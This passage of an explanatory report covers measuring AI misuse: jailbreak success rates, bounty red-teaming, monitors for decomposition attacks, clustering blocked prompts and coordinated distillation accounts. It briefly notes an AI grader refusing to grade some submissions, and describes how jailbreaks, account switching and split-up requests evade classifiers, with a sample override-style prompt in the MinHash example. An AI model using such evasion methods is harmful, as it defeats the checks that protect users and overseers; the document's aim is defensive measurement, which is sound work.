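A single measurement also cannot show a trend. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, describes new test methods and product features but gives no new prevalence figures. The September benchmark cannot provide them either. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, its 1,215 conversations are synthetic, 28.3% of them are emergencies, and its mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the public's ignorance on deliberate secrecy by the large technology companies. Even if OpenAI publishes a second set of figures, they may not be directly comparable with the first,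 as the company has already warned.

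## Measuring how often jailbreaks succeed

Companies and researchers use the name "jailbreak success rate" for three different figures. The live success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts detected in production traffic that end in harmful output. The fixed-set success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts in a fixed test set that still work. The third figure, expert effort, is an amount of work rather than a rate. It counts the hours, queries or bounty submissions that skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

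| Figure | Good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live success rate | Learning what real attackers achieve | Moves when the detector or the mix of attackers changes |
| Fixed-set success rate | Noticing that an update has weakened a safeguard | Contains no attacks newer than the set |
| Expert effort | Judging what a determined attacker would have to spend | Rests on very few discoveries, and depends on the testers' skill, tools and pay |

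### A better detector can nearly triple the live rate

Suppose a company detects 1,000 jailbreak attempts in a week, and graders find that 20 of them produced harmful output. The live success rate is 2%. The next week the company installs a better detector, which finds the same 1,000 attempts plus 40 successful ones of a kind the old detector missed. The rate is now 60 / 1,040, or 5.8%, although users and the model behaved as before.

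The old detector was worse at finding successful attempts than failed ones. If traffic contains S successes and F failures, and the detector's recall is r₁ on successes and r₂ on failures, then

detected successes / detected failures = (S / F) × (r₁ / r₂)

In the example, the old detector found all 980 failures but only a third of the 60 successes, so it understated the odds of success by a factor of three. The measured rate is correct only if the detector's recall is the same for successes and failures, and there is little reason to expect that. A prompt disguised well enough to get past a safety classifier will often get past a detector trained on similar examples. In the extreme case, a company that counts only the prompts its input filter blocked will always report a success rate of zero.

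The measured success rate can also be too high. A detector that reads replies as well as prompts may find successes more easily than failures, because a harmful reply is further evidence of a jailbreak. The rate can fall while the number of harmful outputs stays the same. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. If an old jailbreak then circulates on a forum and 1,000 people paste it in without effect, the rate drops to 1%, but the same 20 harmful outputs still reach users.

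The most practical remedy is to run the new detector over stored traffic from earlier weeks, if the company still has the text. In the example, this gives 5.8% for both weeks, and the apparent rise disappears. Random sampling of unflagged traffic, which corrects other rates, helps little here. If 60 of a service's 10 million weekly conversations are successful jailbreaks, a random sample of 9,000 would almost certainly contain none.

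Retries distort the live rate as well. A user who fails 49 times and succeeds on the fiftieth has a success rate of 2% per attempt, but still gets what they wanted. The team should also report the share of attacking accounts that succeeded at least once.

### Active Monitoring

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a detector specifically for successful jailbreaks. Their four-step method, Active Monitoring, relies on the fact that attackers can reuse a general-purpose jailbreak with a different harmful request.

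1. The system keeps only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from the model, which saves computation.
2. It separates the suspected jailbreak in each prompt from the harmful request that came with it.
3. It combines the suspected jailbreak with several other questions already known to be harmful.
4. It sends each combination to a language model and checks whether the reply is harmful.

If the suspected jailbreak also gets harmful answers to the other questions, the system counts it as real. If it doesn't, the original reply may have been harmful for another reason, such as the model answering a plainly worded request it should have refused. That reply is still a harmful output, but it belongs in a different count. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

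At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output. (The 4.1% appears as a true positive rate in the paper's introduction. This seems to be a slip, since the abstract and the results table both give it as a false negative rate.) At the same false positive rate, PromptGuard, a jailbreak classifier from Meta, missed 13.1%, and a classifier that the researchers kept retraining on its own labels missed only 0.2%. But Active Monitoring needs no human labels or training, and it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained classifier missed.

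Its recall would probably be lower in production. Piet and colleagues studied only general-purpose, handwritten jailbreaks that worked in a single message, and they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. A trick that works for only one question would fail the third step even if it had succeeded in real use. An attack spread over a long conversation might also fail that step.

The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. Across 10 million conversations a week, a rate of 1% means about 100,000 false alarms. If the traffic contained 60 successful jailbreaks, the method would find about 58 of them, and analysts would have to pick them out from among the false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to flag possible new threats for analysts, but consider it unsuitable for retraining classifiers automatically. A company could make the workload manageable by applying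 the method only to accounts that have already set off a classifier several times, but it would then miss anyone whose first attempt worked.

A company that adopts Active Monitoring should expect its live success rate to jump in the first week. The method is designed to find only successes, so it adds to the numerator much faster than to the denominator, as the better detector did in the example above.

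### What counts as a success

A model can comply with a harmful request without giving any useful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under one jailbreak its accuracy fell to 32.3%, and under another to 49%. A grader that checks only whether the model refused would count a confident but wrong answer as a full success.

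Suppose graders review the 60 successes among 1,040 attempts and find that 15 contain enough correct detail to be usable, and that two of those 15 concern a severe harm such as a biological weapon. The success rate is 5.8% if any compliance counts, 1.4% if the answer must be usable, and 0.2% if it must also be severe. Each figure is reasonable to report, but a company that switches from the first to the second between reports will seem to have cut jailbreaks by three-quarters. As with classifier scores, storing separate grades for detail and severity is safer than storing a single verdict.

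To grade how detailed the answers were, Cunningham and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each of their target questions. Language models turned these answers into rubrics, lists of the key information a good answer would contain, and then checked the attackers' answers against them. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's answer. An attack that met this standard on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

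The threshold of half the rubric items is a convention. A response could meet it with information anyone can find in a textbook, or with the information that matters for causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance in its own tests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The success rate also depends on how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues' headline result is that no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions, but testers found one that got answers to more than five. The final system therefore had no universal jailbreaks by the stricter standard, but arguably had one by the paper's own definition, which requires only a majority.

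Automatic graders can also fail to return a grade at all. During a public test in 2025, Anthropic found that its grader, a version of Claude, had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. The company estimates that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. An error that small is harmless when jailbreaks often succeed, but when they rarely do, an ungraded submission recorded as "no harmful output found" could be one of the few successes, so ungraded submissions need their own category.

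### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of jailbreak success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. It says a comparison is fair only if both rates estimate the same quantity and each does so accurately.

Comparisons often break the first condition by allowing one attack more attempts than another. In one study that they re-examine, a new attack had an 89% success rate against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each harmful question and submitted the most promising one, while the older attack generated only one. An attack that works on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

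Chouldechova and colleagues then asked the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 160 questions from another study, without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each question, with the randomness of the output increased, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had a reported success rate of 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repeated sampling.

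A company can avoid this problem by stating the number of attempts with every rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest flagship model, does this for automated attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach as it responds. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against n. For a deployed model, a company could report one success rate for accounts that made one attempt, another for accounts that made up to ten, and so on.

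Prompt sets differ as well, and some contain questions that aren't harmful. The 160 questions above were supposed to violate the policies of large providers, yet in the original study models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try without a jailbreak. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten questions on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be allowed. A company can't learn anything about its safeguards from a "successful jailbreak" on questions that aren't harmful. The same problem arises in live traffic when someone uses a famous jailbreak to ask for a rude poem, so graders need to judge the request separately from the jailbreak.

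Grader errors can also distort comparisons when they differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed against each of two systems exactly half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the grader detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly marks 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly marks 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks clearly less safe only because the grader's errors differ.

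This can happen inside one company when it replaces its model. If the new model declines requests in a different style, perhaps with a long and sympathetic explanation, a grader tuned to the old style may mistake refusals for answers. Earlier researchers' graders often misjudged Claude 2.1 because of its particular way of behaving safely. A team should check the grader by hand on a sample of the new model's replies before trusting any change in the success rate that coincides with the switch.

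### Rerunning a fixed set

Many of these difficulties disappear when a company runs the same test set repeatedly and compares the results. The prompts, the number of attempts and the grader stay the same, so a change in the result probably comes from the system. If 40 of 1,000 prompts succeed on Monday and 90 succeed after an update on Tuesday, the team can list the prompts whose outcome changed and look for what they share. Because a model's answers vary somewhat at random, the team should run each prompt several times to see how much the total varies without an update.

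A change in the jailbreak success rate on a test suite is much more informative than the rate itself. Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The drop is good evidence that the classifiers helped, but 4.4% is not an estimate of how often jailbreaks succeed in real use, and neither are failure rates on other test suites.

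A fixed set of jailbreak prompts can make a new model look more robust than an old one if the prompts were written to beat the old one. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by automated attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that the earlier models should therefore be expected to score low. For example, two models might be equally robust, with 10% of all jailbreaks working against each, but not the same ones. If a set contains only prompts that beat the first model, it will succeed 100% of the time against that model and about 10% of the time against the second.

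According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in a similar way, that choice explains some of the gap, though Astra may still be much more robust. Half the prompts in each part of the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra scoring well merely because it had learned to recognise one attacker's style.

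Keeping test prompts out of training is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose conversations had never gone into training. They then used the same exchanges to choose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers, which makes the combined results look slightly better than they should. The effect is probably small for their best pair, since equal weights did nearly as well.

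A company also has to decide which parts of the system to test. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the model in production, to find out how robust the model itself is. These tests would not reveal a broken classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. Running the test prompts twice, once on the bare model and once through the same route as a customer's request, would show which layer had weakened.

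Even a carefully maintained set of test jailbreaks becomes outdated. OpenAI adds regression tests for jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are needed because a perfect score on old jailbreaks shows only that those jailbreaks still fail.

### What it costs experts to break a system

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, can find jailbreak techniques that no fixed test set contains. The results depend heavily on how the test is designed, as the history of Anthropic's classifiers shows.

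For the first generation, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none succeeded. In February 2025, the company opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak to be universal and another's to be borderline.

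The two systems could have been equally robust, with the difference in results due to luck. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. The demonstration's rate of one in about 3,700 hours is within that range.

The figure of 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak also depends on whom Anthropic counted. It includes only the 339 people who had passed at least one question, because Anthropic wanted to measure robustness against testers with some experience. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

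For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum payment was $25,000–35,000, depending on the round. Because the amount of testing varied, they reported high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
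|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The rates fall as the designs improve, but they are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to break as the previous generation, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The table therefore suggests that the final system is the hardest to break, but doesn't prove it.

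Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their rubrics, raised the top reward and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Cutting those rewards could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers reported, since an attack needs to answer only six questions to count as high-risk. Giving testers the old questions and rubrics would have increased that number. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

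The number of queries is a poor measure of testers' effort. Testers of the final system sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, which suggests that some of them used scripts. If a tester uses a script to send ten times as many queries to find the same weakness, the system looks ten times as robust when effort is counted in queries.

Counting only the hours spent on successful attacks leaves out the testers who failed. One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system after 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. A company that records only the time of successful attacks could see its average fall after making the system harder to break, if slow, patient testers now fail and a lucky few succeed early. It should also log unsuccessful efforts, for example as "more than 40 hours". In the 1,736 hours of testing, no attack on the final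 system got answers to all eight questions. If every hour of testing has the same chance of success, this gives an upper bound of about one such attack per 580 hours, which is under four months of full-time work for one person.

The assumption of equal chances is generous, because some testers are far better than others. For example, outside experts broke the two-stage cascade after the bounty participants had failed. A bounty that ends without a winner may only mean that the best attackers did not enter.

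### Expert effort as a trend

The UK AI Security Institute has the clearest public evidence of a trend. Its late-2025 trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. In the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes. Finding one in the second required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

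Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and how long a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the subject. Davies (2025), head of the Institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company should keep a separate figure for each category of harm, because an average across subjects would hide the weakest one, where an attacker would start.

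More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The Institute found almost no relation between a model's scores on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment in defences such as separate classifiers. Companies therefore have reason to repeat the expert tests when they upgrade to a more capable model.

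Comparing jailbreak times can mislead when the tests cover different subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how the Institute's red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The 2025 test that took seven hours concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily, so six hours for hacking could be a small step backwards from that result or, equally, a large improvement on the 10 minutes that other subjects used to take.

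The testers' methods are also changing. The same article describes the team using a custom algorithm to send an AI system thousands of automated prompts. Davies calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric" and says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. If the time falls from seven hours to three, the safeguards may have weakened or the testers may have built better tools. A company can find out which by having the same team attack both the current system and an unchanged older version in the same week. If breaking the older version also takes less than half as long as it did before, the testers have improved.

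## Finding patterns in repeatedly blocked prompts

The hypothetical service blocks about 19,000 conversations a week. Six hundred similar blocks could come from six determined people or 600 curious ones, and staff would have trouble telling which by reading the prompts one at a time. The team can usually find out by grouping similar prompts and counting the accounts in each group.

### Three ways to group prompts

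The simplest method is exact matching. Software normalises each prompt by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and replacing look-alike characters with standard ones. It then groups prompts whose text is identical. This takes little compute and almost never groups unrelated prompts, but it misses prompts that differ by even one word.

Near-duplicate hashing can match prompts despite small changes in wording. A common version, MinHash, begins by cutting each prompt into overlapping runs of words. "Ignore the rules and tell me about locks" contains six runs of three words. If a second user writes "safes" instead of "locks", only the last run changes. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs the two prompts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both, which here is 5/7, or about 0.71.

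To avoid storing and comparing long lists of runs, MinHash replaces each list with a short signature. A hash function assigns a number to every run in a prompt, and the software keeps only the smallest. The table shows made-up numbers from three hash functions.

| Run of words | Found in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the rules | both | 52 | 17 | 63 |
| the rules and | both | 31 | 88 | 45 |
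| rules and tell | both | 12 | 40 | 79 |
| and tell me | both | 77 | 65 | 28 |
| tell me about | both | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| me about locks | "locks" only | 45 | 33 | 6 |
| me about safes | "safes" only | 68 | 71 | 37 |

The signature of the "locks" prompt is 12, 9, 6 and that of the "safes" prompt is 12, 9, 28. They match in two of three places, so their estimated similarity is 0.67. The estimate works because each of the seven runs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the signatures match in a place whenever that run is one of the five shared ones. With 100 functions instead of three, the standard error is about 0.045.

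Checking every pair of 19,000 signatures would still take 180 million comparisons. The software therefore splits each signature of 100 numbers into 20 bands of five, and compares two prompts only if their signatures match in at least one whole band. For prompts with similarity s, the chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰, which is 98% when s is 0.71 and 5% when s is 0.3.

MinHash works badly on short prompts, since replacing one word in the middle of the example would cut the similarity to 0.33. It also misses translations, paraphrases, and a short instruction repeated word for word in long requests that otherwise differ.

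Embedding similarity catches many of the paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But this method can miss prompts that serve the same harmful task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinGate* that the steps of such a task may concern quite different subjects, so their embeddings are far apart. Grouping prompts more loosely to catch these steps also groups harmless users together merely because they asked about the same subject.

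A team can run all three methods and record which ones found each group. Strangers with the same question rarely phrase it in the same 200 words, so a group that exact matching or MinHash finds probably has a common source. A group that only embeddings find may just be different people asking a popular question.

### Figures to calculate for each group

- **Blocks** in the period, which shows how much of the total the group explains.
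- **Distinct accounts**, and **blocks per account**. The team should look at the largest accounts too, because an average of three blocks can hide one account with 500.
- **Age**, the time since the first block in the group. The team should search older logs before calling a group new, in case the grouping software has only just separated it from another.
- **Growth**, preferably in accounts, because one person with a script can double the number of blocks overnight.
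- **Answered rewordings**, the share of blocked accounts that send a similar prompt within, say, 24 hours and get an answer instead of a block or refusal.

The last figure takes the most work because the answered prompts are not in the blocked data. The software has to search each account's traffic after the block for prompts similar to the blocked one. It should leave out accounts whose prompt was blocked less than 24 hours ago, or every new group will seem to have a low rate. A grader then has to read the answers. Harmful answers mean the safeguards failed, while harmless ones may mean that the first block was a mistake or that the user settled for something permitted.

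### Three groups with about 600 blocks each

Suppose the hypothetical service finds these three groups in one week, and graders label 50 blocked prompts from each.

| | Persistent few | Shared template | Harmless retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 612 | 598 | 605 |
| Distinct accounts | 6 | 520 | 410 |
| Blocks per account | 102 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Age | 5 weeks | 2 days | 10 weeks |
| Accounts in the previous week | 5 | 0 | 402 |
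| Typical Jaccard similarity of two prompts | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Accounts with an answered rewording | 1 (17%) | 31 (6%) | 287 (70%) |
| Labelled prompts that violate policy | 96% | 94% | 4% |

A chart of blocks would show three equal bars, but counting accounts singles out the six that work on the same request week after week. Staff can review all six in a morning and check whether they share payment details or active hours, which could mean one person runs them. The 17% in the table is one success in six, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so the team should read what the successful account received instead of relying on the percentage.

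The other two groups have similar numbers of accounts and of blocks per account, but they differ in age, wording and labels. The 520 accounts sent nearly the same long text within two days, changing only the request at the end, which suggests that somebody published a jailbreak. The team should add the template to its fixed test set and search answered traffic for it, starting with the 31 accounts that got an answer. It should also check when the 520 accounts were created. If most are years old and otherwise ordinary, they probably belong to people who tried something they saw online, and banning them all would be excessive. If most date from the same week, one operator may control them.

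Users of the 410 accounts asked, in their own words, which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most tried again and got a useful answer. Based on the labels, about 580 of the 605 blocks were mistakes, and these made up nearly 6% of the service's false positives that week. The classifier needs correcting, and nothing here calls for action against a user.

### Coordinated accounts that break no rule in any one conversation

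Grouping blocked prompts can't reveal misuse that no safeguard blocks. Tamkin and colleagues describe three such cases, which Anthropic found by also running Clio, its software for grouping conversations by meaning, on ordinary traffic.

In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's usage policy, but investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, which the policy forbids, and removed them.

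In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. The content did break the policy. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were acting together. In the remaining case, several accounts sending a large volume of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

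Several of these attempts used formats that simple string matching would have missed. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff link results to accounts.

The three cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters proved harmless, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the method's precision. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone, and it warns that Clio is not useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse.

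### Account networks in the distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made these attributions itself and has a commercial interest in the matter, but its report is still one of the most detailed public descriptions of coordinated accounts on a language model service.

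The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is over 800 per account per day, enough to trigger a simple usage limit. The operators also inserted the same prompt into every request, so an investigator who had identified that text could probably find the rest of the traffic easily.

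Volume per account is a much weaker clue in the case of Moonshot, another developer. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests in ten days and a network of 5,380 accounts. If the operators spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, like an ordinary customer.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on evidence other than the text of the prompts. Nearly 5,000 of the accounts it links to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each has innocent uses, but thousands of accounts that use all three and send the same prompt are probably connected. Timing can help too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, the operators of a campaign it attributes to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within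 24 hours of its release.

When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. The number of bans, and the fall to zero active accounts in the old pool, would have suggested that the bans had worked. Only a total for the whole campaign, including new accounts using the same prompt, would have shown that it continued. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one.

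Even the investigators' totals depend on what they include. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's earlier figures for Alibaba as more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods only partly overlap, so the ratio of the two exchange totals does not measure growth.

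### Detectors that combine requests

Researchers have begun to automate this kind of investigation. They mostly study decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A single prompt then contains little evidence of the attack, so a detector has to combine evidence from a conversation, an account or many accounts.

Detectors are good at recognizing that something harmful happened in a conversation, but bad at identifying when. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.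 But every monitor did poorly on these attacks when a flag counted only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A late flag can still be included in a weekly count, but it comes too late to prevent harm. The benchmark also allows false positive rates of up to 10%, far more than a large service could accept.

To track accounts over time, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, stored up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger of two models, and from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller one, which had already trained on similar attacks. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because later harmless requests could not replace the suspicious ones. However,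 false positives rose considerably when harmful requests were a small share of a user's traffic. The method also assumes that each user keeps the same account.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and looked across accounts. Their system handles each request as follows.

1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspicion.
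2. The system calculates an embedding and places the request in the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new one.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The test used 50 simulated hacking campaigns mixed into harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each attacking one, the system caught 81–87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor alone caught 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both with a false positive rate of 1.47%. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests,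 so these percentages don't measure how much harm was prevented.

Those false positive rates are too high for automatic blocking on a large service. At 1.47%, the hypothetical company would wrongly refuse requests in about 147,000 conversations a week, nearly fifteen times as many as now. Violating conversations are also rarer on its service than in the simulation, and Brown and colleagues found that their system's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The design seems more useful for choosing which clusters investigators should read.

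Six testers then attacked the system for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They exposed two faults that any grouping system could share. Changes in vocabulary split one attack across neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous old entries stayed in a cluster and caused false positives. In response, the researchers let a request belong to several clusters and removed duplicate entries. Unexpectedly, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same attack after changing user IDs. This is good evidence for grouping blocked prompts across accounts as well as within them.

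TwinGate, the system by Sun, Li and colleagues, uses no account data. It has two encoders, which are models that produce embeddings. One learns to place the parts of a harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. The other stays unchanged and helps prevent harmless requests on related subjects from counting as an attack. In tests on a dataset of 3.62 million requests, the system detected more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The same three models divided the tasks into parts for both training and testing, so the system could perform worse against real attackers.

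*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports that caution with a later, stricter test. All ten defences in the test, including an adapted version of TwinGate, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

### When one account is not one person

A business customer may send thousands of people's requests through a single account, so a figure per account is not always a figure per person. At the service's normal block rate of 0.19%, a customer with 20,000 conversations a week would have 38 blocks, but 38 blocks from one person would deserve attention. The team should compare accounts by block rate as well as count, and use customers' pseudonymous user codes where it has them.

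Shared network addresses cause the same problem, because everyone at a university or on one mobile network may appear to come from the same place. Illicit sharing is harder to spot. Anthropic's September report describes one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It also describes attackers using a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. Any prompts blocked in such a case would be recorded against the company.

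The opposite error occurs when one person uses many accounts. If each of the six persistent users had used 20 accounts, the table would show 120 accounts with about five blocks each, which would look more like many separate users. Linking accounts by payment details or timing would correct some of this error, but looser matching would also link more unrelated people. Sun, Zhao and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms, noting that splitting one actor's history lets misuse through, while merging unrelated users causes false blocks.

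### When a group stops growing

A fall in blocked prompts can mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a technique that works. Anthropic describes one AI company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. The number of rejected requests would have spiked during the harmless experiment and could have appeared to return to normal during the successful attack.

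Suppose blocks in the shared-template group fall from 598 to 90 the following week. The team should check what the group's 520 accounts are doing now. If most have gone back to ordinary use, people have probably lost interest in the template. If 200 of them are still asking about the same subjects and getting answers, graders should read a sample of those answers that day. The team should also search for similar requests from accounts outside the group, because the people who succeeded may have moved to new accounts.

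## Finding new kinds of unsafe output

A safety classifier can count only the kinds of harm that people have already defined. Suppose a company's classifier scores replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a new model starts telling parents to calculate a child's medicine dose by scaling down the adult dose. That advice could injure a child, but it scores low in all four categories, so the company's monitoring dashboard counts it as safe.

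Graders with longer lists still can't identify a kind of harm that isn't on the list. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, so their results could not have shown a new category. Adding an "other" category lets the team track how many outputs fit none of the listed ones, but 300 such outputs could be one new problem or 300 unrelated oddities. Stratified sampling makes new harms even harder to find, because it concentrates on conversations with high classifier scores.

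Some gaps in a classifier's coverage are deliberate. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. The company's September 2026 threat report describes two research projects that redesigned venoms and toxins and therefore went ahead largely unimpeded. A chart of the classifier's flags would have shown little of either project.

To find harms that nobody has listed, a team can use software to group conversations by what happens in them, then read the groups. The best-documented example is Clio, Anthropic's clustering software.

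### Choosing and summarising the sample

The team first chooses which conversations to group. A random sample can contain any kind of harm, but it will include few cases of a rare one. If a harm occurs in 400 of the hypothetical service's 10 million weekly conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about four cases. If the harm is medical and the team samples only medical conversations, which make up 5% of traffic, a sample of the same size will contain about 80. However, this requires the team to guess the right subject in advance.

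New features and public events can suggest where to look for new kinds of unsafe output. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and its staff ran Clio on conversations that involved this ability. Before that year's US elections, a small model selected conversations about politics or voting, and Clio grouped them. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its policy already prohibited, so this search mostly found more of a known violation.

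A language model then answers a question about each sampled conversation in one or two sentences. The software groups only these answers, so the question largely determines what the team can find. Clio's standard question is what the user's overall request was. That suits a search for misuse, but it would put the bad dosing advice among thousands of good replies about children's medicines. If the question were what in the reply could cause harm, the bad replies would be grouped together.

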